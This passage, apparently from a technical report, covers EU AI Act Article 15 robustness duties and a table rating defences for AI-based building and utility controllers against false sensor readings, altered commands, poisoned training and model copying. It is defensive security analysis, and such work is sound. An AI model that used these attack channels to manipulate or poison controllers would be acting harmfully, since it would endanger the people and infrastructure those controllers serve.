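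Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, manipulated model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It explicitly covers inputs and outputs, but does not specify how large a false reading the system must withstand or whether a test must include an attacker who knows the defence.

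The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in managing road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A controller that only lowers a building's energy bill may not be on it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

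### Measures against channels

The table shows how much each measure protects against the five channels of influence described earlier, with another column for an attacker who wants to copy or predict the controller. "Little" means the measure was not designed for that channel and any benefit is incidental.

| Measure | False observations | Altered commands | Shared surroundings | Delay or loss | Poisoned learning | Copying and prediction |
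|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Makes small, hidden changes harder | Little | Little | No | No | Hides gradients; leaves behaviour visible |
| Encrypted control | Hides values; needs authentication to stop changes | Same | No | No | No | Hides signals; leaves physical effects visible |
| Message authentication | On the network, but not at the sensor | On the network | No | Exposes old messages; cannot stop blocking | Protects data in transit | No |
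| Redundant sensors | If enough of them stay genuine | Confirm the effect | Confirm the effect | Cover the loss of one sensor | No | No |
| Limits on queries and logs | Hinder preparation | Hinder preparation | Hinder preparation | No | No | Partly; an eavesdropper can record anew |
| Robust training | Within the budget and attacks tested | Little | Little | Little | No | No |
| Certified bounds | One action at a time, within the budget | No | No | No | No | No |
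| Shield | If its own readings are genuine | If it sits after the point of attack | For hazards it can sense | If its own data are current | Limits a poisoned policy | No |
| Separate hardware limit | For the limit it guards | For the limit it guards | For the limit it guards | For the limit it guards | For the limit it guards | No |
| Manual control | If the operator has genuine readings | If the operator has a separate command path | If the plant is slow enough | If the plant is slow enough | Once somebody notices | Ends the policy's role |
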